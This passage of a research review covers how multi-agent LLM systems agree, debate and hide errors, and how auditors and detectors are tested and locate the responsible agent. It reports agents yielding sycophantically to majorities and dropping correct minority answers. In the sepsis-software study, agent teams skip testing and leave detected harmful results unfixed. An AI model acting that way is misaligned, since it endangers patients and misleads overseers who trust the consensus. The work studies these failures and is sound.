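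Agreement between models is stronger evidence of correctness when there are many possible wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, models choose from a short list of options, so wrong models often pick the same one. This is probably part of the reason the two GPQA results differ. Ding's models chose between four options, while the errors Liu describes are free-text answers, such as a number with a unit, which are much less likely to match by chance. Agreement between computer programs is even stronger evidence, because they must give the same outputs on many inputs to count as agreeing. In Liu's test on programming problems, 95.2% of the programs were correct when all four models agreed, compared with 52.9% when they didn't.

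Agreement can be weak evidence even when a question has many possible answers. GSM8K also asks for numbers, but agreement there multiplied the odds of correctness by only 1.8, because about half of the few remaining errors were unanimous. In the mathematics problems that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied, when a wrong answer won the vote, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers on one benchmark and 20% to 63% on another. If a question invites a particular misreading, models can arrive at the same wrong number.

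The members of a panel should also be about equally accurate. In Liu's four-model panel, removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 70% to 77%, while removing either of the other two lowered it to 50%. The Colombian vote had the same problem, since the weakest of its 15 models was right on only 58% of the questions and had as many votes as the best. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, employers that each used a recent, accurate model hired more of the best applicants than employers that used a random mixture, even though the recent models were more alike.

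A model's agreement with itself is sometimes more informative than agreement between different models. At equal accuracy on AIME 2024, different models chose the right answer more often than one model answering repeatedly, but the level of agreement among the repeated answers better separated right decisions from wrong ones. Which method to use may therefore depend on whether a team wants the best answer or wants to know which answers to check.

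In the web-page example, these results suggest trusting agreement on the calculation more than agreement on the explanation. If two agents separately calculate the standard error from the counts and both get 2.2 percentage points, they are probably right, because most mistakes would produce different numbers. If both say that customers trust the new design, they have picked a familiar explanation from a small set of plausible ones, without any data on trust. The tutoring study suggests that adding a third agent wouldn't help much. Agents need the option to answer "cannot be determined", but providing it isn't enough, since the models in that study had such an option and used it less than half as often as the experts.

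Agreement can also reduce the number of answers needed, even if it isn't treated as proof that they are correct. Liu queried two models first, and two more only if the first two disagreed. This was as accurate as always querying all four, and needed an average of 2.2 answers per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA. In a simulation, Ding found that stopping once a model's answers had settled would have used 60% fewer samples and left the error rate unchanged at about 60%.

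## Does discussion between agents remove errors or hide them?

Agents can make the same mistake even when they answer separately. Discussion lets them correct mistakes that a vote would keep, but it also lets them pass mistakes to one another. Suppose three agents read the web-page counts and answer whether the new page increases purchases. Two say yes, because 12% is more than 10%. The third calculates the standard error and answers that the counts don't show whether it does. A vote would give "yes". In a discussion, the first two might repeat the calculation and change their answers, or the third might give in to the majority. All three would agree either way, so their agreement doesn't show whether the discussion corrected the mistake.

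### How a debate round works

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested multi-agent debate, the usual procedure for discussion between agents. Five copies of a model first answer a question separately. In each round, every agent receives the question and all the agents' latest responses, and is told to use them as advice when revising its answer. After the last round, a program takes the majority answer. The table compares the results with those of a vote on the first answers, averaged over seven benchmarks.

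| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting without debate did best for both models. For Qwen, voting's lead over two rounds of debate came entirely from 100 arithmetic questions, where voting was right on 99% and debate on 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods scored about the same (73.2% and 73.4%). For Llama, voting led by about 2.5 points even without the arithmetic questions. With GPT-4, debate and voting scored within two points of each other on all four benchmarks.

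Earlier studies reported that debate beats voting, but Choi and colleagues suspect that some of those results arose because programs missed correct answers written in free text. When they used an earlier study's program to extract Qwen's answers to school mathematics problems, debate scored 75% and voting 67%. When they told the agents to put the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting 94%.

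### Why debate might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which an agent's belief works like a collection of votes. The agent starts with a weight for each possible answer, and picks an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. In each round, it adds one vote for every answer it reads. If the right answer has the share p of a total weight A, and c of the n answers it reads are right, its new belief in the right answer is:

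$$p' = \frac{pA + c}{A + n}$$

If all the agents hold the same belief, each of the n answers is right with probability p, so c is np on average. The expected new belief is then (pA + np)/(A + n), which equals p. A given debate can raise or lower the belief, but the average doesn't change, so the sequence of beliefs is a martingale.

For example, suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, which is a 60% belief in the right answer. An immediate majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If each agent instead reads all five answers, including its own, before the vote, its belief rises to 70% when four of them are right and falls to 40% when only one is. Averaged over possible first rounds, the belief is still 60%, but all five agents now share the same belief, which depends on how many first answers happened to be right. A vote at this point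 is right 66.7% of the time. In this model, the gain over a single agent comes from voting, and debate slightly reduces it.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a ring, which read only their neighbours, may not. A weaker result about the group's combined belief applies to a mixture of different models if all the agents read one another and all beliefs have the same total weight.

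A more important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In the web-page example, the standard error would have no more influence than another vote for "cannot be determined". Because the theorem leaves out arguments, it can't show that they fail to correct errors. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) extends the same model and finds that the expected belief in the correct answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar rise for agents trained to criticise answers well. Belief in the correct answer could also fall if wrong explanations tended to be more persuasive than right ones.

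The experiments show signs of such a downward drift. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy over five rounds as essentially flat, but Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The reported averages also start at round 1, while in the paper's notation the answers before any debate are round 0. On arithmetic, Qwen's average at round 1 was 54%, while a single Qwen agent scored 81%. If the first exchange caused that difference, most of the loss in accuracy happened before the rounds described as flat.

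Choi and colleagues also tried rules that pull agents towards the previous round's majority. For Qwen, these rules raised the average after two rounds from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the result of a vote without debate.

### Debate compared with working alone

Debate shows an agent other opinions, but also gives the agent a second and third attempt. To separate these effects, Bertalanič and Fortuna gave some agents the same instruction to revise without showing them anyone else's answer (*The Cost of Consensus*, 2026). Each team had ten copies of one small model, three rounds and a final vote. "Agreement" in the table is the share of agents that gave the most common answer. GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard difficult multiple-choice questions.

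| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, alone | Agreement, debate | Agreement, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
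| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |

Debate was never more accurate than revising alone, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. But it raised agreement by 8 to 21 points for Qwen and Llama. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's agents were wrong more often after debating than after revising alone, yet someone who treated agreement as confidence would trust the debating team more. Debate also used more than twice as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, because every agent read the output of nine others.

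In another test, agents received explanations of unrelated problems instead of other agents' answers. Qwen then scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard, higher than with relevant explanations. Some of the unrelated texts may have contained useful arithmetic, but the result is hard to explain if agents were learning from one another's reasoning.

Discussion corrected some errors. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents changed 18.8% of wrong answers to right ones and 6.9% of right answers to wrong ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the final vote for losing this improvement. A simpler explanation is that agents working alone improved at least as much. Ministral agents, by contrast, abandoned 70% of their right answers on GSM-Hard after reading the other agents' responses.

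Two of the paper's other measures are less informative than they look. One is the share of questions on which some agent had the right answer but the team did not. For Ministral on MMLU-Hard it was 19 points, but as with the Colombian law questions, some agent could be right by guessing. The 32-point gap on GSM-Hard is more informative, because an agent is unlikely to guess a large number correctly. The other measure is the "sycophancy" rate, the share of agents that adopted the previous majority answer, which was as high as 85.5%. It rises and falls with the general level of agreement, so it may largely count agents that already held that answer.

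These results cover identical small models without roles or tools. The researchers cut the models' explanations to 140 tokens before passing them on, which might have left long arguments incomplete.

### When debate beats voting

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the gain over voting into three parts:

$$\text{gain} = HR + NI - VL$$

H is the share of questions where at least one agent has the right answer but the majority is wrong, and R is the share of these that debate corrects. N is the share of questions where no agent is right, and I is the share of these where debate produces the right answer. V is the share of questions where the majority is right, and L is the share of these where debate makes the final answer wrong. Debate can therefore help only if the right answers it recovers from a minority or produces during discussion outnumber the right majority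 answers it overturns.

In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3 4B discussed 300 questions from a range of subjects for five rounds. The counts below were calculated from the reported percentages.

| | Before debate | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 217 | 229 |
| Majority wrong, but an agent has the right answer | 35 | 0 |
| No agent has the right answer | 48 | 71 |

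Debate reduced the number of questions the majority got wrong from 83 to 71, but afterwards no agent held the right answer to any of those 71. Before the debate, at least one agent had the right answer to 35 of the 83, so someone who looked into the disagreements could have found it.

Qwen3 averaged 74.8% over eight tests with ordinary debate, compared with 71.6% with voting that used a matched amount of compute. Most of that gain comes from 60 questions on moral disputes, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. OLMo 3 7B gained about two points on average but did worse on both mathematics tests.

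The evidence that agents respond to reasons is stronger. Zhao and colleagues gave agents pairs of explanations of equal length, one correct and one wrong, after removing every mention of the answer. On both question sets, the correct explanations moved both models further towards the right answer than the wrong ones did. Agents that only counted votes, as in Choi and colleagues' theorem, would not have reacted to the explanations. In another test, three short messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 33% to 66%, but an agent that accepts whatever it reads would improve just as much.

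### A misread image in a medical panel

Discussion can also spread a false observation. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answered a multiple-choice question about a pathology image. It correctly chose A, but its description mistook the specimen label for a "surgical clamp" and the picture for a view of an operation. The other agents built on that description instead of returning to the image, and the discussion ended with all of them choosing B. Checking the first agent's description against the image could have stopped the error before the discussion began, but checking only its answer would not have, because the answer was right.

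This example comes from MedAgentAudit, a study of six medical multi-agent systems. In most of them, agents act as doctors who analyse and discuss a case, and another agent writes the conclusion from their views. The researchers ran 600 questions through every system with four different models, for 14,400 cases in total. An LLM judge, somewhat stricter than medical experts, checked for ten types of failure. Each rate below is the share of cases with at least one failure of that type, among the cases where the check applied.

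| Failure | Cases | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported observation | 16.63% | An error in the reasoning, though the final answer may be right |
| Required text or image ignored | 4.59% | An answer without evidence, which may be right by luck |
| Role unsuited to the case | 22.71% | Missing expertise |
| Specialist gives only a general reply | 42.73% | Little added expertise |
| Initial view repeated | 98.42% | Mostly a matter of style |
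| Conflict left unresolved | 9.33% | At least one of the conflicting claims is wrong |
| Correct minority overruled | 5.11% | Harm: the system had the right answer and dropped it |
| Conclusion rests on an agent's role (authority bias) | 28.76% | A bad reason, though the specialist may be right |
| Incompatible reasons merged | 5.48% | At least one of the reasons is wrong |
| Answer changes between rounds on the same findings | 18.53% | At least one of the answers is wrong, but the change may be a correction |

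Repetition, found in 98.42% of cases, is the least alarming of the failures. An agent that repeats a correct initial answer does no harm, and a failure this common can't be used to distinguish good conclusions from bad ones. Repetition does mean, however, that a later agent's approval is not a second opinion. Agents can still review each other's work usefully. In one case, a reviewer pointed out that 30 attempts at placing a breathing tube were too few to dismiss the two in which the tube had ended up in the gullet.

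The 5.11% is a share of all 10,056 cases checked, including those with no correct minority, so it understates how readily the systems drop a correct minority when there is one. In one case where this happened, a radiology agent saw that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but the conclusion followed two other agents that called them normal. A simple majority vote would have made the same mistake, so the rate shows how often correct minorities are dropped but not whether discussion is the cause.

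Zhu and colleagues also report that failures become more common as discussion continues. Authority bias appeared in 35% of first-round conclusions and 69% of third-round ones, and overruled minorities rose from about 4% to 18%. But several of the systems stop once the agents agree, so the third round contains mostly disputed cases, and the rise may reflect this selection as much as the effect of discussion. Accuracy was higher than a single model's for some combinations of model and questions, but lower for many where the single model was already strong.

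### The same answer for incompatible reasons

In another of the medical cases, three specialist agents chose the same option by applying incompatible rules for staging cancer. The agent that wrote the conclusion described the conflict as a difference in terminology. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, tried to measure how often agents agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In their example, three agents correctly recommend atropine for a patient with a slow heartbeat, but give three mutually exclusive explanations of how the drug works.

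Their score considers only agents that chose the majority answer. A program splits each explanation into steps and compares every step with every step of the other agent's explanation. A pair of steps scores −1 if a small language model finds a contradiction between them, and otherwise scores by how similar they are in meaning. The program keeps the best match for each step and averages the results. It also reports similarity alone and the share of best matches that are contradictions.

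Three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered two sets of about 500 medical questions, before and after one round of debate. Wang and Yang designed the version called "structured debate".

| Measure | Standard, before | Standard, after | Structured, before | Structured, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA: contradictions | 10.4% | 3.5% | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| MedQA: similarity | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.835 | 0.912 |
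| MedThink-Bench: contradictions | 14.4% | 5.4% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| MedThink-Bench: similarity | 0.801 | 0.769 | 0.836 | 0.914 |

After standard debate, the agents contradicted each other less, but their explanations became less similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. The drop in similarity is small, and on MedQA the change in the combined score could be due to chance. Explanations can also become less similar for a harmless reason, such as each agent adding a different valid point.

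The fall in contradictions is also uncertain. After standard debate, the program left out about 15% of the questions, probably harder ones, because no two agents gave the same answer. If all of these counted as complete contradictions, the rate after debate would be 18.2% on MedQA and 18.8% on MedThink-Bench, higher than the 10.8% and 16.1% for agents that voted without debate. That assumption is extreme, and debate would increase contradictions only if the rate among the omitted questions exceeded about 52% on MedQA and 81% on MedThink-Bench. With or without this adjustment, the combined score is lower after debate than for independent voting.

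More fundamentally, the published formula can hide contradictions. Because the program keeps the best match, a step counts as contradicted only if it contradicts every step of the other explanation. Two agents could disagree about how atropine works and still score no contradiction if each explanation also contained a compatible sentence about treating a slow heartbeat.

In structured debate, every agent must state a claim and a ground, which is a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim. In the debate round, each agent must also agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent. An agent that disagrees must give its own ground. In the web-page example, one agent might claim that the new page increases purchases, on the ground that 12% exceeds 10%. Another would disagree, on the ground that the gap is only 0.9 standard errors.

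This raised the combined score above that of standard debate by 1.4 standard deviations on MedQA and 1.6 on MedThink-Bench. Some of the gain comes from the format, since explanations with the same layout score as more alike even before any debate. Agents that repeat one another's claims would also raise the score. The score correlates only weakly with human judgement (0.26 on 50 pairs of explanations rated by three annotators).

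Wang and Yang state that the score doesn't measure correctness. Agents can give the same wrong reason, and the structured format doesn't check whether a ground is true. For example, three agents could score almost perfectly if they all claimed that customers trust the new design, on the ground that good design builds trust.

### When no agent checks the whole

Agents that work on separate parts of a task may also leave checking to others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model, write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between safety and savings. A single agent did the same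 task for comparison.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another.

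In the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, detected harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix those they detected. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the sepsis gap, but in the news task the link was consistent for only one model. The 84% may also be somewhat too high, because the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome.

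Some of the obvious remedies did not work reliably:

- **Review:** dedicated reviewers, programmers reviewing one another and review by the manager all failed to close the gap consistently, even with instructions to look for safety problems.
- **Group chat:** this helped somewhat in the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but not reliably elsewhere.
- **A safety lead:** one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. This often worked, but not with every model.
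- **A safety document:** the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This helped modestly, apparently by making each agent more cautious, since teams didn't test any more than before.
- **Lead and document together:** this was the most reliable remedy. It brought teams close to the single agent in nearly every case, although Opus 4.6 still trailed by 8 points on the news task.

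The experiment covers only Claude models, and it measured safety choices, not hallucinated claims. But its division of work resembles the web-page chain. In that chain, an agent that can open the counts and change any part of the report would correspond to the safety lead, and the company's written standard of proof would correspond to the document.

### Using disagreement to choose what to review

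If discussion tends to remove disagreement, a pipeline should save the agents' answers before discussion starts, because they can help a person decide what to check. *Disagreement as Data* (Tajik, Simon and colleagues, 2026) compares the agents' reasons as well as their answers. Two agents with different personalities labelled excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions, for example as "encouragement" or "guiding feedback". A program measured how similar their written reasoning was in 9,746 pairs.

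| | Similar reasons | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 47% | 23% |
| Different labels | 3% | 28% |

In 23% of the excerpts, a third of all the agreements, the agents chose the same label for different reasons. A person who reviewed only the excerpts with different labels would miss these cases, from which the researchers learned that some labels covered several kinds of teaching. In another 3%, the agents chose different labels for similar reasons, which suggested that some categories overlap.

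It is less clear whether different reasons also point to wrong labels. Tajik and colleagues compared the similarity scores with how reliably human coders had agreed in earlier work. Reasons were most alike for clear categories such as greetings, and varied more for categories on which people had agreed less. A low score therefore suggests that a case is ambiguous, which is a good reason to ask a person but doesn't mean the label is wrong. The differences are also small. Average similarity was 0.957 when the labels matched and 0.904 when they didn't, so a team would need to set its own threshold using examples it had already checked.

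In the web-page report, this method would flag the causal claim if one agent credited trust in the design and another credited faster loading. It would flag nothing if both agents credited trust.

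## How are detectors tested, and can they find the agent responsible?

A published detection rate could be the percentage of unsupported claims found, of steps that introduced such claims, or of faulty reports. Suppose a detector flags the causal claim and the remark about trust in the web-page report but misses the advice to introduce the page abroad. It has found two of the three unsupported claims (67%). The interpretation agent wrote both flagged statements and the writing agent added the advice, so the detector has found one of the two steps that introduced an unsupported claim (50%). It has also found the only faulty report (100%).

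### Counting steps and counting cases

Two systems can look similar when unsupported observations are counted per step but very different when they are counted per case. In their study of medical panels, Zhu and colleagues report both the share of checked steps with an unsupported observation and the share of cases with at least one. In HealthcareAgent, one agent analyses the case and others review the analysis. The auditor checked one analysis per case, so both rates were 10.9%. In MAC, several agents debate, and the auditor checked an average of 4.4 steps per case. MAC's rate was 11.1% per step but 21.1% per case.

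A doctor who receives one answer per patient probably cares more about the rate per case, while an engineer who wants to know whether debate makes individual agents less careful needs the rate per step. False alarms also add up, so a detector that wrongly flags 2% of sound steps will flag 8% to 10% of flawless cases with four or five steps, if its mistakes are independent.

### Planted errors, natural errors and new models

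An evaluator who plants errors knows where each one begins and needs no expert to label it. Singh and Pawar could therefore follow 346 wrong figures through their financial pipeline and measure how detection fell along the way. However, a program can plant only errors that someone has thought of. Changing 48 buyers to 68 is easy, but inventing a remark as plausible as the one about trust is much harder. A detector that catches the wrong number may well accept such a remark.

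Natural errors are more realistic, but annotators have to find them first. If they overlook an unsupported claim, the test counts a detector that flags it as raising a false alarm and one that misses it as correct.

A detector may also learn the habits of particular models instead of general signs of hallucination. *Halluscoring 2026*, a competition on Arabic question answering, tested for this by withholding some questions and some answering models from the training data. It measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best AUC was 0.772 on new questions and 0.767 on new questions answered by new models.

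New models therefore made little difference, although the second test had only 412 answers from two models. It matters more that both scores were low, since even the best detectors ranked such a pair wrongly almost a quarter of the time. The competition limited detectors to models with at most 13 billion parameters and banned search tools, so these scores don't show what a larger model with access to the evidence could do.

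### Experts' labels and related models

For natural errors, a detector's score depends on who sets the reference labels. In the medical study, three experts judged each validation example, and their majority verdict became the reference label. Their agreement averaged 0.631 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, but was only 0.414 on whether a conclusion had merged incompatible reasons. On that question, the auditor agreed with the majority verdict more closely (Cohen's kappa 0.80) than the experts agreed with one another. This doesn't show that the auditor is better than an expert, because a majority verdict removes some individual mistakes. Three other experts might also have produced noticeably different reference labels.

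The auditor ran on Gemini 3 Flash, as did some of the agents it checked. On image questions, it found unsupported observations in 4.1% of steps by Gemini agents and 8.8% of steps by GPT-5.2 agents, though the two groups had similar shares of correct final answers (83% and 80%). Gemini may describe images better, or the auditor may misread an image in the same way as the agent and so miss the error, much as the grading models in Kim and colleagues' study accepted mistakes they had made themselves.

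On text questions, GPT-5.2 had a slightly lower rate than Gemini (0.4% compared with 0.7%), so the auditor doesn't seem to favour its own model in general. The published validation pools all the models, so it can't rule out a shared weakness with images. Auditing a sample of the same steps with a model from another developer would be a fairly easy way to check for one.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

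Some evaluations avoid these difficulties by checking only the final answer, so they miss errors that still lead to a correct one. An agent could correctly answer that the web-page test doesn't establish an effect, but only because it misread 400 visitors per page as 40. The same misreading would lead to a wrong answer in a test with a larger gap.

In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in law. They tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. An LLM judge read the whole record of each run, including searches and intermediate reasoning, and compared it with a checklist for that question. Their classification has 19 types of legal error, such as citing Article 1300 of a civil code that has 1,260 articles, and eight types of procedural error, such as misreading a search result.

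On questions with a fixed answer, 68% of the correct answers came from runs with at least one legal error, averaged over the 18 combinations, with a range of 61% to 78%. Procedural errors accompanied 37% of the correct answers, but the range was much wider, from 7% to 85%. Better software and models could therefore largely prevent procedural errors, but no combination came close to preventing legal ones.

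The 68% figure is probably too high for ordinary legal questions, for two reasons. Zhou and colleagues kept a fixed-answer question only if six other models had each failed it in all four attempts, so the questions are unusually hard. The measure also counts a run as faulty if the judge reports even one of the 19 error types. If the judge wrongly reported each type in 5% of flawless runs, and these mistakes were independent, it would find a legal error in 62% of those runs (1 − 0.95¹⁹). If only ten types applied to a question, the figure would still be 40%. The judge agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of decisions, but that figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors.

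The result also depends on whether one counts faulty runs or the errors in them. Qwen3.6-27B had the smallest share of runs with any legal error (87.5%) when it used the ReAct method, which alternates reasoning with tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in the legal system LawThinker, had a slightly larger share (88.1%) but made a smaller share of the possible types of error per run (25.8% compared with 28.6%). Neither measure accounts for how serious an error is, and some types tend to occur together. Confusing the rank of legal sources and mixing up legal doctrines coincided seven times as often as expected by chance, so one misunderstanding may be counted as two errors.

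All of these agents ran on a single model. Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer could matter more in a pipeline because other agents can build on it, as a medical panel did when one agent misread an image.

### Recalculating the medical auditor's sensitivity

Zhu and colleagues report that their auditor has an average sensitivity of 0.965, meaning that it finds 96.5% of failures. To measure this, they took 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had not, for each of the ten types of failure. They then compared its verdicts with those of the experts:

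| | Experts find a failure | Experts find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor flagged the step | 152 | 48 | 200 |
| Auditor did not flag it | 6 | 194 | 200 |

Pooling the types gives a sensitivity of 152 out of 158, or 96%. But the researchers chose the sample by the auditor's own verdicts, so exactly half of the steps are flagged ones. What the sample measures directly is that 76% of flags are correct (152 of 200) and that 3% of unflagged steps contain a failure (6 of 200). Sensitivity depends on how many steps the auditor flags in actual use. If that share is f, then:

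$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{0.76f}{0.76f + 0.03(1-f)}$$

Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 steps and flags 50, about 38 of them correctly. Of the 950 unflagged steps, 3%, or about 29, also contain a failure. The auditor has found 38 of 67 failures, or 57%.

| Share of steps flagged | Failures found (sensitivity) | Sound steps passed (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the validation sample | 96% | 80% |
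| 20% | 86% | 94% |
| 10% | 74% | 97% |
| 5% | 57% | 99% |

The 57% is uncertain because it rests on six missed failures. The 95% interval for the 3% is about 1% to 6%, so the sensitivity at a 5% flag rate could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%.

The auditor also flags some of the ten failure types far more often than others, so sensitivity must be calculated separately for each. For unsupported observations, the experts confirmed 13 of 20 flags and found 2 failures among the 20 unflagged steps. The auditor flagged 10.4% of steps for this failure in the main study, which gives a sensitivity of about 43% instead of the reported 87%. For repeated views, which it flagged in 86.9% of steps, the sensitivity is 98%, compared with the reported 90%. These estimates are rough because the experts checked only 20 unflagged steps for each type. The 43% could plausibly be anything from about 20% to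 85%.

In the validation sample, the auditor flagged 200 failures, while the experts found 158. In the main study, it flagged 10.4% of steps as having an unsupported observation, but the corrected estimate is about 16%. The auditor probably raises too many false alarms and still undercounts these steps.

The researchers could weight the existing labels by the real flag rates without collecting new data. A more precise answer would require experts to read many more unflagged steps, which is tedious because nearly all of them are sound.

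### Locating the step where an error began

A flag on the final report doesn't show which part of the pipeline to repair. *Who and When*, a benchmark from 2025, made it a separate task to examine the record of a failed multi-agent run and name the agent responsible and the step at which it went wrong. *AgentHallu* applies this idea to hallucinations, and asks for the step responsible and an explanation of the error. It contains 693 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks, averaging 7.6 steps, and 443 of the runs end in a plausible but wrong answer. If the record shows which agent wrote each step, finding the right step also identifies the agent.

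The benchmark sorts errors into five categories. Planning errors introduce false facts or set unsuitable subgoals. Retrieval errors include bad search queries and summaries that misrepresent what the agent found. Reasoning errors are wrong inferences or calculations. Human-interaction errors come from incorrect user messages. Tool-use errors include calling the wrong tool or giving it the wrong input. The table shows how often models found the right step when they read the whole record at once.

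| Category | Best model in the category | Average of five proprietary models | Average of eight open models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 31.3% (GPT-5) | 26.9% | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| Retrieval | 45.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 34.6% | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| Reasoning | 64.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 54.9% | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Human interaction | 61.6% (GPT-5 mini) | 47.9% | 17.0% | 7.4% |
| Tool use | 19.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 11.6% | 6.3% | 7.2% |
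| All | 41.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 35.7% | 10.9% | 8.7% |

Deciding whether a run contained a hallucination was easier than finding the step where it occurred. GPT-5 made the first judgment correctly for 70.6% of runs, but found the right step in only 32.7% of the runs that contained one.

The annotators also found it hard to locate errors. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on whether a run was hallucinated in 98.9% of cases, on the category in 81.9% and on the step in 77.9%, without correcting for chance agreement. They agreed on the step most often in tasks built around tool use (85.4%), where models did worst, so ambiguous labels don't seem to explain the models' trouble with tools. These tasks may be harder because a reader has to keep track of what each call changed, such as which files now exist, whereas a faulty inference is visible in the text.

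The researchers removed from the benchmark every run on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same verdict, so detectors should be more accurate on an ordinary mixture of runs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the reference solutions that the annotators worked from, which may have given them an advantage. Gemini came first, but GPT-5 finished slightly behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, so any advantage was not consistent. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

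Showing GPT-5 the record one step at a time, and stopping at the first error it reported, raised its accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, the highest in the paper. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 19.0% to 35.9% with the same method, which used roughly two to three and a half times as many tokens. Stopping early may help partly because the labels name the earliest responsible step. When GPT-5 saw the whole record at once, it found the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps but only 23.9% of those with eleven or more, although the chance of guessing correctly also falls as the number of steps grows.

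### The first wrong step and the decisive one

*AgentHallu* follows Who and When in defining the responsible step by what would happen if someone corrected it. Let y be the final answer of a run and y* the right answer. For each step t, replace that step with a correct version, let the agents continue from there, and call the new answer y₍ₜ₎. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction turns a wrong answer into a right one:

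$$t^* = \min\{\,t : y \neq y^* \text{ and } y_{(t)} = y^*\,\}$$

The first wrong step may not meet this condition. Suppose the extraction agent in the web-page chain records 398 visitors to the old page instead of 400, and the interpretation agent then treats the higher purchase rate on the new page as proof of an effect. The extraction error came first, but only correcting the interpretation gives the right answer, "cannot be determined".

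If an analysis contains two serious errors, there may be no responsible step under this definition, because correcting either error alone may not fix the conclusion. Suppose visitors were assigned to the pages at random, but the extraction agent records 68 buyers on the new page instead of 48, and the interpretation agent doesn't test for significance. If someone corrects only the count, the interpretation agent still compares 12% with 10% and concludes that the new page works. If someone corrects only the interpretation, the agent runs the test on 68 buyers and finds a significant difference.

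Agents' outputs also vary between runs, so a corrected rerun can succeed by chance. If the later agents would reach the right answer in 30% of reruns anyway, a single rerun after correcting a harmless step has a 30% chance of making that step look responsible. An engineer would have to repeat the corrected rerun several times and compare the results with uncorrected reruns. The benchmark's annotators instead read the record and traced each error backwards through it, which requires no reruns but relies on their judgement of what the agents would have done.

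The definition also applies only to runs with a wrong final answer, so all of the legal agents' correct answers with faulty reasoning would count as free of hallucinations. To trace an unsupported claim such as the one about trust, an engineer would have to find which correction removes that claim from the report, regardless of how it affects the rest of the answer.

### Failures that belong to no single agent

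Sometimes no single agent is clearly responsible for an error. The claim about trust got into the web-page report because of an instruction to explain the result and because the reviewer didn't have the counts. Using a different model would not fix either problem.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, argue that many failures are of this sort. They studied more than 200 records from seven multi-agent systems, three of them for writing software, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Their classification, MAST, has three groups:

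| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues (5 types) | Disobeying the task or role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents (6 types) | Withholding information, ignoring another agent, not asking for clarification | 36.9% |
| Task verification (3 types) | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, checking wrongly | 21.3% |

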